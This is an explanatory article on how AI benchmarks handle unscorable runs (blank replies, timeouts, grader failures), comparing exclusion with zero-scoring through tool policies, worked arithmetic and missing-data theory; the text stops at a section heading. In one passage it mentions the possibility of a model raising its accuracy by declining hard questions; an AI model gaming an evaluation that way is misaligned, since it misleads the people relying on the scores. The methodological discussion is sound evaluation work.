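# Unscorable cases in AI benchmarks: leaving them out of the average or counting them as zero

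## What is an unscorable case, and why must someone decide what it counts for?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each system's result is usually one number, such as "72% correct", and readers rank the systems by it. That number is an average, so every run included in it must have a score. Some runs end without one because the model returns a blank reply, a server drops the connection, or the program that marks the answers crashes. Whoever computes the average must decide how to treat these unscorable cases. The two usual choices are to leave them out and to count them as zero, and these can produce quite different numbers for the same system from the same runs.

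### From single scores to an average

A case is one unit that should receive a score: a question, a task, or one run of a task. AI systems rarely behave identically twice, so the AI company Anthropic, in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends running each task several times and calls each attempt a trial. A benchmark of 100 tasks may therefore have 300 or 500 cases.

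A grader assigns the score. It can be code that compares the answer with a key or runs a test suite, a second AI model that checks the answer against a list of criteria, or a person. Many graders give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail; others give partial credit on a scale such as 0 to 100. The evaluation harness is the software that sends the tasks to the model, records what comes back, calls the grader and combines the results.

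In the last step, the harness adds up the scores and divides by the number of cases, the denominator. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a work on what benchmark results can prove, describes the same procedure for machine learning in general, which calculates an error for each item and then averages the errors over all examples in the dataset. This requires a result for every example. When one is missing, the evaluator must decide what to add to the sum, if anything, and whether to count the case in the denominator.

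A missing score differs from a score of zero. *Benchy*, a language for specifying benchmarks (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), stores the two differently. It records a 0 for a readable answer that is wrong in every field, and a "null", meaning no value, for an answer that breaks the required format or a run in which the call to the AI system failed. Its final average nevertheless adds zero for each null and keeps the case in the denominator. So even a team that records the difference must still decide how to count the missing scores.

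### Five causes

An unscorable case is one for which the evaluation obtained no valid score, whatever the cause. The causes fall into five groups.

The first is the model's own output. A user asks which vaccine a patient is due for, and the model returns nothing, refuses, or answers in a form that the scoring program cannot read. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on the rules that Australian doctors must follow and required each answer as one block of JSON, a structured text format. Twice, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sent two blocks, the second correcting the first. A human examiner might well have accepted the correction, but the scoring program was built to read one answer and could not parse either reply.

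A run can also reach a limit before the AI agent finishes. For example, an agent reconciling a company's ledger may still be opening spreadsheets when it uses up its allowed steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Some runs in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks, end this way. The log may contain hours of sensible work, but the agent has submitted no final answer to grade.

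An infrastructure failure is a breakdown in the systems around the model. For example, the container (the isolated computing environment in which an agent works) may fail halfway through a task, or the provider's API (the interface through which software calls the model) may reject the request. Epstein had to drop one model, Gemma 4 31B, because the provider rejected all 284 calls to it. Those rejections are no evidence of whether the model knows Australian clinical rules.

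In the fourth group, the model did its part but the grader failed. Suppose a second model marks essays and is told to finish with "correct" or "incorrect", but it writes two paragraphs of comments and never gives a verdict. The essay might have been excellent. For this reason, *Scoring Policy*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software, Inspect, classes a grader model as part of the measuring instrument. Unreadable text from the model under test is that model's failure, while unreadable text from the grader leaves the model's work unjudged, though the two can look much alike in a log.

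Finally, the metric can be mathematically undefined. A restaurant with no reviews has no average rating, which is different from a rating of zero. The same problem arises when a benchmark measures a feature that a good output may lack. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) grades AI-built web pages on 24 metrics, including the consistency of the icons' style. If that metric were the share of icons that match, the harness would have to divide zero by zero for a page with no icons, even though nothing had broken and the page might be just what the user wanted.

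Real cases do not always fit neatly into one of these groups. A timeout may come from a slow model or from an overloaded server. In *ReactionBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how viewers react to videos, one model had complete scores for 226 videos and none for another 24. The call records show that the model attempted all 24, but the raw replies and error traces are gone, so nobody can tell whether the failure came from reading the output, serving the model or running the job. Sometimes the test itself is at fault. Of the 38 results missing from Epstein's final table of 7,952, 28 belonged to a single question. Its supplied text came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed the rule in its 2020 edition. All 28 models had therefore received the wrong rule, and Epstein withdrew those results.

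Some researchers try to settle such matters before the first run. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study across languages, lists twelve ways a run can end, from memory exhaustion and content-policy rejection to a correct answer, and specifies which label takes precedence when a run fits more than one. These rules make the labelling consistent, but someone must still decide how to score each label. The plan does this separately, counting only a verified correct answer as a success and nearly everything else as a failure.

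### Two ways to count the same run

Suppose that an AI system attempts 10 tasks. It passes 6 and fails 2. The other 2 are unscorable.

Excluding the unscorable cases leaves them out of both the sum and the count, so the system has 6 passes on 8 tasks, or 75%. Scoring them as zero keeps them in the count, so the system has 6 passes on 10 tasks, or 60%.

| | Passes | Denominator | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
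| Exclusion | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Zero-scoring | 6 | 10 | 60% |

The sum is 6 in both rows, so the 15-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the denominator. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. A reader who sees only "75%" or "60%" can't tell that two tasks have no score, or which rule the evaluator applied to them.

Coverage is the share of planned cases that received a valid score, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. When coverage is close to complete, the choice of rule tends to matter less. In *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark in which models build websites from audio and video material, every model produced usable output on at least 95% of the 918 instances, and the same models led all three tracks whether unusable outputs counted as zero or were left out. Epstein excluded unreadable replies, and reports that counting them as wrong would have lowered Claude Fable 5 from 82.2% to 81.0%, a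 small change but large enough to matter when two systems are a point apart. But Epstein gave no score at all to Qwen 3.8 27B, which returned 67 empty replies to 284 calls, because any score would have rested on a biased subset of the questions.

Someone always decides what an unscorable case counts for, even if only by accepting the evaluation tool's default setting. These defaults differ from one tool to another.

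### What quantity should the score estimate?

The dispute between 75% and 60% lacks a stated estimand, the statistical term for the exact quantity that a reported score is meant to estimate. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies the term to AI rankings and points out that one set of runs can support several scores, each for a different question. Systems may rank differently under different estimands.

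Somebody has to decide which question the score for the 10 tasks should answer before either 75% or 60% can be correct. One obvious question is how good the system's work is when there is work to judge, and 75% is a natural answer to it. The other is how often a user who hands over a task gets a good result. The natural answer to that is 60%, since a user who receives nothing has not received a good result.

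Evaluators have to decide what a benchmark score means even when no scores are missing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean. When scores are missing, evaluators must also decide how to count the unscorable cases. That choice is easier to overlook because it may be set by a line of code whose programmer wasn't thinking about it.

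Scoring models on all questions can rank them differently from scoring them only on the questions they answered. Epstein's answer form let models decline explicitly. A decline was a valid outcome with its own heading, so it was not an unscorable case, but the arithmetic is the same. Kimi K2.6 declined 14.7% of the questions. It was right on 61.8% of all questions and 72.4% of those it answered, and counting only answered questions moves it ahead of four models that otherwise beat it. The uncertainty ranges around these scores overlap, so the ranks deserve little weight, but the gap of more than ten points between Kimi K2.6's two scores matters to a buyer. A clinic where a doctor handles every declined question might prefer the score on answered questions, while a clinic with nobody to do that needs the score on all questions.

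*AgentLens* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair software, finds a similar difference when it scores the quality of the agents' working process. GPT-4o ranked third of eight models when only its successful attempts counted, and fourth when all its attempts did. Part of that drop occurs because the measure awards points for success itself; without those points, GPT-4o stayed third. The two averages still describe different things, because the first covers only how cleanly the model works when it succeeds, and GPT-4o succeeded on barely a third of the tasks.

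Scoring a skill only on the runs that test it sometimes corrects a wrong diagnosis. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examines AI agents on long security tasks, in which a later step depends on something the agent must first establish. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked poor at the later step, but in most runs it never got that far. Its low overall success rate was therefore a bad measure of its skill at that step, though a fair measure of its reliability.

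A single paper may need both rules. In *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) test whether models can infer from first-person video what a person is trying to do. They count a missing or invalid answer as zero in the main ranking because they regard coverage as part of performance. In a side experiment, they compared four models on clips with more or less of the preceding video, and the providers' automatic checks persistently rejected seven of the files. They removed the affected cases for all four models, since a rejected file shows nothing about how a model uses context. They write that the two policies "address different estimands and should not be conflated".

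Their reasoning also shows that the right figure depends on which of the five causes made a task unscorable, as well as on the question being asked. The second question was how often a user gets a good result. If the 2 unscorable tasks were blank replies, a user would have received those blanks too, and 60% is right. If the evaluator's grader crashed on both, the system may have done both tasks well, and a real user would have received the finished work despite the crash. The 60% figure then counts a fault in the evaluator's equipment against the system. If there was one blank reply and one grader crash, a third figure becomes defensible, which is 6 passes out of 9, or 67%.

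Excluding the 2 unscored tasks also has a weakness, because the resulting 75% describes the system's work in general only if those tasks were much like the 8 that have scores. But long, hard tasks are more likely to run out of time, for example, so the excluded tasks can be the ones on which the system would have done worst.

The practical advice is therefore to settle the purpose of a test first. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group formed by nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to start by stating why they are running the test, because the purpose affects everything down to how they score and report results. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to customer conversations. Its scheme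 first sorts them by whether the agent completed every valid request and, if not, what prevented it. Conversations that broke off early, or that no agent could have resolved, have separate categories, so they do not automatically count against the agent.

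## What do evaluation tools and benchmark authors do with these cases?

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software, has a written policy that covers most of the ways a run can fail. Other tools and benchmarks have simpler rules, and several count a case as zero where Inspect would leave it out.

### How Inspect records a failure

In Inspect, a sample is a single question or task, and a scorer is the grader. Under UK AISI's published policy, a scorer can do three things with a sample.

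Usually it returns a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Inspect converts the verdict to a number and keeps the sample in the denominator.

If something breaks during scoring, such as an API call, a container or the scoring code itself, the scorer raises an error, meaning it stops with a message about what went wrong. Inspect saves the message with the sample, which gets no score.

A scorer can also finish without producing a score, typically because it couldn't interpret a grader model's output. It then returns an "unscored" result, which Inspect stores as NaN ("not a number"), a special value that programming languages use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Inspect leaves NaN values out of the average and counts how many it left out.

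UK AISI illustrates the policy with four samples. The model answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly. The scorer raises an error on the third, and the grader model's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Only the first two samples have scores, so the accuracy is 1/2. Counting the other two as zero would make it 1/4.

Coverage in this example is 50%, but Inspect's summary counts only three of the four planned samples, two as scored and one as unscored. The third sample's error appears only in that sample's own record. The counts also omit any sample for which the scorer returns nothing.

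The figure of 0.5 also assumes that the run finished. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that, by default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, so these four samples would yield no accuracy until somebody resumed the run. An evaluator can set Inspect to continue after errors, or to allow errors up to a limit. A limit of 10% wouldn't help here, since one error in four is 25%.

Another setting, `score_on_error`, can bring a failed sample back into the average. Suppose the third sample had failed earlier, while the model was still working on it. With the setting on, Inspect runs the scorer on whatever the model had produced by then. If the scorer marks that partial work incorrect, the sample is included in the average as a 0 and the accuracy becomes 1/3.

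This differs slightly from zero-scoring because partial work can pass. An agent may have saved the right file just before the crash. UK AISI offers the setting for tests in which a crash is a meaningful result, such as when an agent breaks down halfway through a job. But the setting applies to every sample in a run. If the network dropped during one sample and the agent crashed its own program during another, Inspect would score both on their partial work, and the first would probably get a zero because of the network failure.

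### Whose text is unreadable?

Inspect's built-in scorers treat unreadable text from the model differently from unreadable text from the grader. If a prompt tells the model to end with "ANSWER: B", and the model argues sensibly for option B but leaves out that line, Inspect's pattern-matching scorers mark the reply incorrect. If a grader model fails to give a readable verdict, Inspect leaves the sample unscored and excludes it from the average.

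The zero for the first reply does carry information about the model, since a user whose software expects a certain format would also have had trouble with that reply.

Inspect can store a reason with each result, so an evaluator can later separate wrong answers from unreadable ones. Three of the standard reasons are for problems with the model's reply (a bad format, a refusal or an empty reply), one is for problems with the grader, and one is for other scoring failures. The average doesn't show this difference, because an empty reply and a wrong answer both count as 0.

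The same principle applies to faults in the test, since a model can't fairly lose a point for a question that has no answer key. According to UK AISI's *Scorers*, the multiple-choice scorer raises an error if a question has no choices, and the mathematics scorer raises one if it has no usable reference answer.

Inspect doesn't always keep to this division. Its mathematics scorer has a time limit for deciding whether two expressions are equal, and if the comparison runs out of time, the scorer marks the answer incorrect without recording a reason. A correct formula in an awkward form could therefore get a zero. In UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, a teaching example measures the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply, and returns 0 if the reference answer has no words. An empty reference answer leaves the metric undefined and is also a fault in the answer key, so the general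 policy would call for an error.

The rule also depends on the prompt asking for the format that the scorer looks for. UK AISI tells users to make the two formats match. If the prompt doesn't mention "ANSWER:", the rule penalizes the model for the evaluator's mistake.

Some other projects make a similar distinction. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the documentation for a medical-imaging benchmark, describes a second pass in which a judge model searches replies for answers. The benchmark labels replies that never state an answer separately from those that could not be read because the judge was unusable and the ordinary pattern search had also failed. These unreadable replies make up about 0.4% of all responses, and MedVision presents that figure as the error rate of its own pipeline.

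By contrast, sample code from Arize, a company that makes tools for monitoring AI systems, gives a score of 0.0 when the output is missing, when it doesn't match the expected pattern, and when the pattern itself is invalid. Only the labels distinguish the three. If the evaluator made a typing error that invalidated the pattern, every model would therefore get zero on every case.

### How repeated runs can hide a missing score

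If a tool runs each task several times, it can also drop missing scores when averaging the repeats. By default, Inspect averages the repeats of each sample and then averages the samples. It leaves unscored repeats out of the first average.

If a sample is run twice, with one run correct and the other unscored, the average across the runs includes only the correct one, so the sample's score is 1.0. UK AISI notes that Inspect then reports one scored sample and no unscored samples, because it counts after combining the repeats. If the grader failed on one of the two runs for each of 100 tasks, the summary would show 100 scored samples and none unscored, even though half of the 200 runs had no score. The full log still records NaN for each unscored run, so anyone who has it can see which runs have no score.

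Averaging in two stages also changes how much each run counts. Suppose one task has a pass and a run left unscored because the grader failed, and a second task has two fails. By default, Inspect scores the first task 1 and the second 0, for an accuracy of 50%, so the one pass counts as much as the two fails combined. Pooling all the runs and excluding the unscored one gives 1 pass out of 3, or 33%, and counting it as zero gives 1 out of 4, or 25%.

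Evaluators can combine repeats in other ways, one of which can turn valid scores into an unscored result. The "majority" option in UK AISI's list returns the score that more than half of the repeats share, or an unscored result if there isn't one. Inspect excludes unscored results, so a task that the model passes once and fails once is left out of the average, whereas the default would have given it 0.5. With an even number of repeats, this option removes exactly the tasks on which the model is evenly split.

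Some scorers return several numbers per sample, such as one for accuracy and one for style. If one of these numbers is missing, Inspect raises an error by default, but the author can set it to skip the sample or count it as zero instead. Inspect always skips NaN, regardless of this setting.

### Benchmarks that keep every case in the denominator

Benchmark authors who publish a ranking often prefer a stricter rule than Inspect's. The benchmark language Benchy marks each example as valid, invalid output, or execution error. It stores a null for a failed run but adds zero to the average. Daniel and colleagues chose the zero so that failed examples still count in the result.

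They also publish the counts, so readers can recompute the average without the invalid examples. Their sample report has 100 examples, of which 96 are valid, and an overall score of 0.86. The scores therefore add up to 86, and dividing by 96 instead of 100 gives about 0.90.

Benchy counts timeouts and failures at the model's provider as execution errors, so an outage lowers a system's score as much as a malformed answer does. It treats only dataset faults differently. If one record breaks the declared format, Benchy aborts the run and produces no score. Benchy compares each field with the answer key exactly, so it doesn't use a grader model.

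In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the strict rule to 21 models and 12,484 questions from Japan's licensing exams for health professions. They mark a question wrong if the model refuses, if its reply is unreadable, if the call to the model fails, or if the result is missing from their records and backups. Their reasons are that the rule keeps the denominator the same for every model and stops a model from raising its accuracy by declining hard questions.

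The second reason fits refusals well but server timeouts poorly, because a model doesn't choose to be unavailable. That leaves the fixed denominator as the reason for counting infrastructure failures as wrong, but dropping the affected question for every model would also give a fixed denominator. Xun and colleagues drop 93 questions this way, all of which the health ministry had withdrawn or had published no single usable answer for.

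Under a strict rule, each correct answer that the scoring program misreads becomes a zero, so the program needs to accept answers in many forms. The JMed48k scorer tries seven ways of finding an answer in a reply, in a fixed order. It accepts circled digits, full-width Japanese punctuation, the full text of an option, and a LaTeX box whose first characters were lost in other software.

*norregel* (2026), a benchmark on numerical values in Norwegian law, also uses a fixed denominator. Refusals, empty replies and calls that still fail after retries are classed as "uninterpretable", and every reported share is out of all answers. Before running any model, the developers tested the scorer on 49 awkward answer formats and 800 synthetic answers, and it classified them all as expected. They also gave it the official answers as if they were model output, and it marked all 916 main questions correct.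 These tests make it less likely that a zero comes from a faulty scorer, though one could still come from a server failure.

A fixed denominator causes a different problem when a judge model assigns the scores. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents behave in games that mix cooperation and competition. Claude Opus 4.5 scores the reasoning behind each decision from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, and the agent's result is the sum divided by the number of decisions. If a judgement is unreadable, the decision still counts in the denominator, so the formula needs a value for the missing judgement. Using zero would lower the agent's result because of the judge's failure.

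### Retrying, withholding and other mixed policies

Many infrastructure failures go away on a second attempt, so evaluators often retry before they apply any scoring rule. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines nine evaluations into one index, retries a failed API call up to 30 times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its staff then review every question that still has no result, and the company withholds any result that persistent failures have distorted.

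This process still leaves failures when every available provider of a proprietary model blocks a particular question. Artificial Analysis accepts that such blocks may lower the model's score but describes the effect as not material.

Individual evaluations within the index have their own rules. In AutomationBench-AA, agents carry out office workflows across several business applications, and a task that ends in an error scores 0. There are 657 tasks, so each error lowers the score on that evaluation by at most 0.15 percentage points, and the evaluation makes up 5% of the index. In GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, each model attempts 100 tasks five times, and Artificial Analysis always divides by 500. A single published index can thus combine withheld results, zeros for errors and fixed denominators, and few readers of the overall score would know which rule applied to which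 evaluation.

Earlier evaluators sometimes retried refusals as well. In *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors* (2023), the researchers discarded any reply in which the model declined to give medical advice or to help with an exam, and asked the question again in a new session. They counted a reply as wrong if it discussed every option without choosing one. Refusals therefore didn't lower GPT-4's score, whereas a model loses a point for refusing in JMed48k.

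Repeating only the failed cases can favour some inputs over others, and UK AISI warns users to check whether retried samples score differently from the rest.

Other benchmarks exclude cases from one metric while keeping them in another. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of medical answers, rates each response on several dimensions. If the model refuses and provides no medical content, the judge records the refusal on the first dimension and marks the next two "N/A".

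HELM, the evaluation framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, contains a metric for social bias that works in a similar way. In the reference documentation from CRFM, the metric divides by the number of answers other than "unknown". An "unknown" is a valid answer, like an explicit decline, but it shows why leaving cases out is sometimes the only sensible rule. For questions whose text does supply the answer, the metric is

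bias = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1

The bias score runs from −1, when every answer other than "unknown" goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every one fits it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are "unknown", 8 fit the stereotype and 2 go against it. Its score is 2 × 8/10 − 1, or 0.6. Dividing by all 100 answers would give −0.84, and the model would seem strongly biased against the stereotype even though 8 of the 10 answers that weren't "unknown" fit it.

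### Zeros and guesses in widely used scripts

The evaluation software *lm-evaluation-harness* is widely used, and *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes it as the de facto community standard. Its pipeline, described in *Scoring & Metrics*, scores each response, reduces any repeats to one value per question, and then aggregates the values, usually by taking the mean. The pipeline has no separate state for a response that could not be scored, so whoever writes the metric has to assign each one a number.

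The example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Metrics & Filters* gives a score of zero to a reply that contains no digits. A filter searches the model's reply for digits and passes on an empty string if it finds none. The metric then tries to convert the filtered reply and the reference answer to numbers. The empty string causes an error, which the metric catches, returning 0.0.

For a reply without digits, this matches Inspect's rule. But the same few lines also apply to an unreadable reference answer. If the answer key contains "twelve" instead of "12", every model gets a zero on that question, including those that answered 12. Inspect's mathematics scorer would instead raise an error if it couldn't parse the key.

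lm-evaluation-harness gives little help to an author who wants to exclude a case instead. The code in *lm_eval.scorers* passes every stored value to the averaging function without first removing NaN, so with an ordinary mean, a single NaN would make the whole score NaN. A custom scorer can exclude a question from a metric's average by leaving that metric out of the question's results, but the software doesn't flag the omission. The sample count it returns is the length of the longest list of values across all metrics, so if another metric had a value for every question, the count would not show that any were missing.

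Unlike Inspect, *lm-evaluation-harness* scores only the first repeat unless the author specifies otherwise. With 64 repeats, an unreadable first reply can therefore produce a zero even if the other 63 are readable and correct.

Authors can at least measure how much the rule for reading answers affects the score. lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* explains how to run several filters over the same replies and report a score for each. If a strict filter requires the phrase "The answer is" and a lenient one doesn't, the gap between the two scores roughly shows how many points the model lost to formatting.

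MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice benchmark with more than 12,000 questions and up to ten options each. Its original script picked an option at random when it could not find an answer in a reply, rather than leaving the question out or counting it as zero. The script searches for a phrase such as "The answer is (X)", then tries a backup pattern, and picks at random only if both fail, according to *MMLU Pro*, an online summary of the benchmark's paper. *Ollama MMLU Pro*, an adaptation of the script for other model servers, keeps the random guess and includes it in the total score, as the original did.

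If a script replaces 100 unreadable replies with random guesses among ten options, about 10 will be correct. The model gets credit for these guesses, so it scores slightly higher than it would under zero-scoring. The number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of 3, so scoring the same replies twice can give different results unless the script uses a fixed random seed.

Users of the current *MMLU-Pro* repository can instead rerun questions that received no answer, using an option in a newer script. The repository's instructions describe this option but don't mention the random guess, so they don't show whether the developers have removed it. TIGER-AI-Lab, the group behind the benchmark, also reports that different methods of extracting answers have only a minor effect on the results.

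The table compares the main policies. Its last column shows whether a reader can tell from the summary results how many cases had no valid score.

| Tool or benchmark | Cause of failure | Treatment | Coverage reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, from UK AISI | Model's output is empty or unreadable | Incorrect, counts as 0 | No separate count; the log can hold a reason |
| Inspect | Grader model's verdict is unreadable | Excluded | Yes, but only after combining repeats |
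| Inspect | Error in the machinery or scoring code | Run stops by default; if it continues, excluded | Only in each sample's record |
| Benchy, from Daniel and colleagues | Invalid output or failed call | Stored as null, counts as 0 | Yes, by type of failure |
| Benchy | Faulty dataset | Run aborts without a score | Not applicable |
| JMed48k, from Xun and colleagues | Refusal, unreadable reply, failed call or lost result | Counts as wrong | Not in the main results tables |
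| JMed48k | No usable official answer | Excluded for every model | Yes, 93 questions |
| Artificial Analysis, general policy | API call fails 30 times | Manual review; affected results withheld | No coverage figure in the general policy |
| AutomationBench-AA | Task ends in an error | Counts as 0 | No coverage figure in the scoring rule |
| lm-evaluation-harness, example metric | Reply or reference answer isn't a number | Counts as 0 | No |
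| MMLU-Pro, original script | No answer found in the reply | Random guess | Guesses included in the total score |

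## How far does each rule move the average, and when does it reverse a ranking?

An evaluator can judge either rule by how far its result is from the full mean, the average the system would have had if every planned case had received a valid score. The full mean is unknown while scores are missing, but a little algebra gives a formula for each rule's error. The formulas show what an evaluator would have to believe about the missing cases to prefer one rule to the other.

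### The error under each rule

Let u be the unscorable share of the planned cases, m the mean score of the cases that have scores, and h the mean score that the unscorable cases would have had. Then

full mean = (1 − u)m + uh

Excluding unscorable cases gives a score of m, which differs from the full mean by u(m − h). Counting them as zero gives (1 − u)m, which differs from the full mean by −uh.

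If no score can be negative, counting unscorable cases as zero never makes the average too high, and the average is correct only if all of those cases would have scored 0. Leaving them out makes the average too high if the system would have done worse on them than on the other cases, and too low if it would have done better.

In the earlier example of 10 tasks, the system passed 6, failed 2 and had 2 unscorable, so u is 0.2 and m is 75%. The errors depend on how many of the 2 missing tasks it would have passed:

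| Passes among the 2 missing tasks | Full mean | Error of exclusion (75%) | Error of zero-scoring (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | +15 points | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | +5 points | −10 points |
| 2 | 80% | −5 points | −20 points |

Both errors contain the factor u, so u doesn't affect which is larger. Exclusion is closer to the full mean when the distance between m and h is less than h. For non-negative scores with m above 0, this is true exactly when h is more than half of m, meaning the system would have done more than half as well on the missing cases as on the scored ones.

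To justify excluding cases, an evaluator therefore only has to believe that the system would have done half as well on them as on the rest. That is easy to believe after a server outage, but much harder if the missing cases are the ones on which an agent ran out of time.

### When the two rules disagree about who leads

If two systems have the same unscorable share, zero-scoring multiplies both averages by the same number and leaves their order alone. A reversal needs unequal coverage. System A leads system B under exclusion but trails under zero-scoring when

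m_A > m_B and (1 − u_A)m_A < (1 − u_B)m_B

Put another way, the ratio of A's average to B's must be above 1 but below the ratio of B's coverage to A's.

Suppose systems A and B each attempt 100 tasks. A passes 63 of the 90 tasks on which it has a score, and its other 10 are unscorable. B has a score on all 100 and passes 66. A leads 70% to 66% when unscorable tasks are excluded but trails 63% to 66% when they count as zero. The ranking reverses because A's average under exclusion is only about 1.06 times B's, while B has scores on about 1.11 times as many tasks as A.

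The correct order depends on how A would have done on its 10 missing tasks. A would have tied with B by passing 3 of them and beaten it by passing 4. The rule that comes closer to a system's full mean can still get the order wrong. If B had passed 68 tasks and A would have passed 4 of its missing 10, A's full mean would be 67%. Exclusion would give A 70%, which is closer than the 63% from zero-scoring, but it would rank A above B when A should be one point behind.

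Such a reversal occurs in a benchmark on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system for interpreting a person's date and time of birth. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 2,492 multiple-choice questions and counted empty or invalid replies as wrong. The last column below shows the scores of the top three models divided by their shares of valid replies.

| Model | Invalid replies | Score with invalid replies as wrong | Score on valid replies only |
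|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 4.98% | 75.56% | 79.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.24% | 75.08% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.98% | 74.84% | 79.6% |

Qwen moves from third to first, and GLM from second to third. Qwen's average on valid replies is 1.058 times GLM's, and GLM's coverage is 1.061 times Qwen's, so the two only just meet the condition for a reversal. Neither order is very reliable, because Li and Huang found no statistically detectable difference among the three models on the original 3,000 questions, from which they selected the 2,492.

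The more two systems differ in coverage, the larger the lead that zero-scoring can reverse. In *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of whether models know their own limits, the share of replies that the software couldn't read averages 5.9% and ranges from 0% to 16%. Suppose one system has 16% unreadable replies and scores 70% on the rest, while another has full coverage and scores 59%. The first system leads by 11 points if unreadable replies are left out, but counting them as zero lowers its score to 58.8% and puts it behind the second.

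### Three reasons for a missing score

Whether h is likely to be close to m depends on why the scores are missing. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. That paper defined "missing at random" but did not mention "missing completely at random" (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013, *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*). *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates all three kinds with a school survey in which some pupils' weights are missing.

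Data are **missing completely at random** when, for example, pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, so the losses have nothing to do with age, weight or anything else in the survey. The closest equivalent in a benchmark is an outage that stops runs before the model has done anything. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 runs to see how often 23 models take actions that people would disapprove of. About 6% of runs failed, and another 1% failed at first but succeeded when retried. More than 95% of the failures came from external infrastructure, such as the step that fetches the API key. They also came in short bursts during which every new run failed. The researchers therefore expect that most of these runs failed before the model produced any output, so its behaviour couldn't have affected which runs were missing.

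Exclusion is unbiased here because h equals m on average, though it leaves a smaller sample. Zero-scoring makes the result too low by u × m, so with 6% of runs missing, a true rate of 50% would come out as 47%. In this study a 0 would also have meant good behaviour, so zero-scoring would have credited the models with behaving well in runs that never started.

Järviniemi and colleagues point out that errors spread evenly over API calls could distort the results if the number of turns in a run is related to its outcome. Suppose that each call has a 1% chance of ending the run. A task that takes 5 calls then has a 95% chance of finishing, but one that takes 100 calls has only a 37% chance. Exclusion therefore removes long tasks more often, and if long tasks are also hard, it makes the system look better than it is.

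An outage can also affect some tasks more than others because of when they ran. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) measures how much models differ on 15 written scenarios that have no single correct answer. In 40 of its 450 runs, one of the 16 models gave no output. The missing outputs fell in one continuous stretch of runs, which suggests a temporary fault at a provider. But of MiniMax M3's 38 missing outputs, 36 were on four scenarios.

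Values are **missing at random** when, among cases with the same recorded features, the losses are unrelated to the missing values. Despite the name, the losses can follow a pattern, because they may depend on the features the evaluator has recorded. In the school survey, older pupils refuse to give their weight more often than younger ones, but within each age group the refusals are unrelated to weight.

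Something similar can happen when models mark schoolwork. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) found that English assessments were more likely to time out. If the timeouts within English are unrelated to how well the model would have marked each answer, the scores are missing at random given the subject. If long, disorganized answers time out more often and are also harder to mark, the evaluator would have to account for length and structure as well.

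Exclusion biases the overall average here, but each group's average is still unbiased. An evaluator can calculate each group's average from the scored cases, multiply it by the group's known share of all cases, and add the results. Mohan and Pearl use this procedure to recover the pupils' weights, since school records give everyone's age. The procedure requires some scored cases in every group.

Data are **missing not at random**, also called informative missingness, when the missing value itself affects whether it is missing, as when obese pupils withhold their weight out of embarrassment. In a benchmark, this can happen when an agent is looking for a bug. If it finds the bug, it submits a fix and stops. If it doesn't, it keeps looking until it runs out of tokens. Even among tasks of the same type and length, most of the unscored ones would have been failures.

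Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulate an extreme version in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They pick some questions at random, delete every wrong answer to them and keep the right ones. Under exclusion, any model with answers left on those questions would get a perfect score on them. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the deletion removes 20 of its 40 wrong answers. Exclusion gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. Zero-scoring gives the correct 60%, because none of the deleted answers was right (h is 0).

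Evaluators often can't tell which kind of missing data they have. Qu and colleagues list safety refusals with network delays as missing completely at random, because they regard both as external to the model's ability, but they also give questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random. An evaluator can check whether missing scores cluster by subject, length or time, because the logs contain that information. It is much harder to check whether a score's absence depends on what the score would have been. Mohan and Pearl derived tests that can rule out some assumptions, but they also write that a working statistician can hardly ever decide whether data are missing at random.

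Scoring every case in one run doesn't guarantee that future runs will do the same. Seaman and colleagues describe two statisticians who disagreed about whether a dataset with nothing missing counted as "missing at random". Heitjan said it did because he was judging the data in hand, while Diggle said it didn't because he was judging the process that could have lost some of it. An evaluator who plans to reuse a pipeline should think about the process, because the pipeline might drop the hardest tasks next time.

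### Losses that change the mix of tasks
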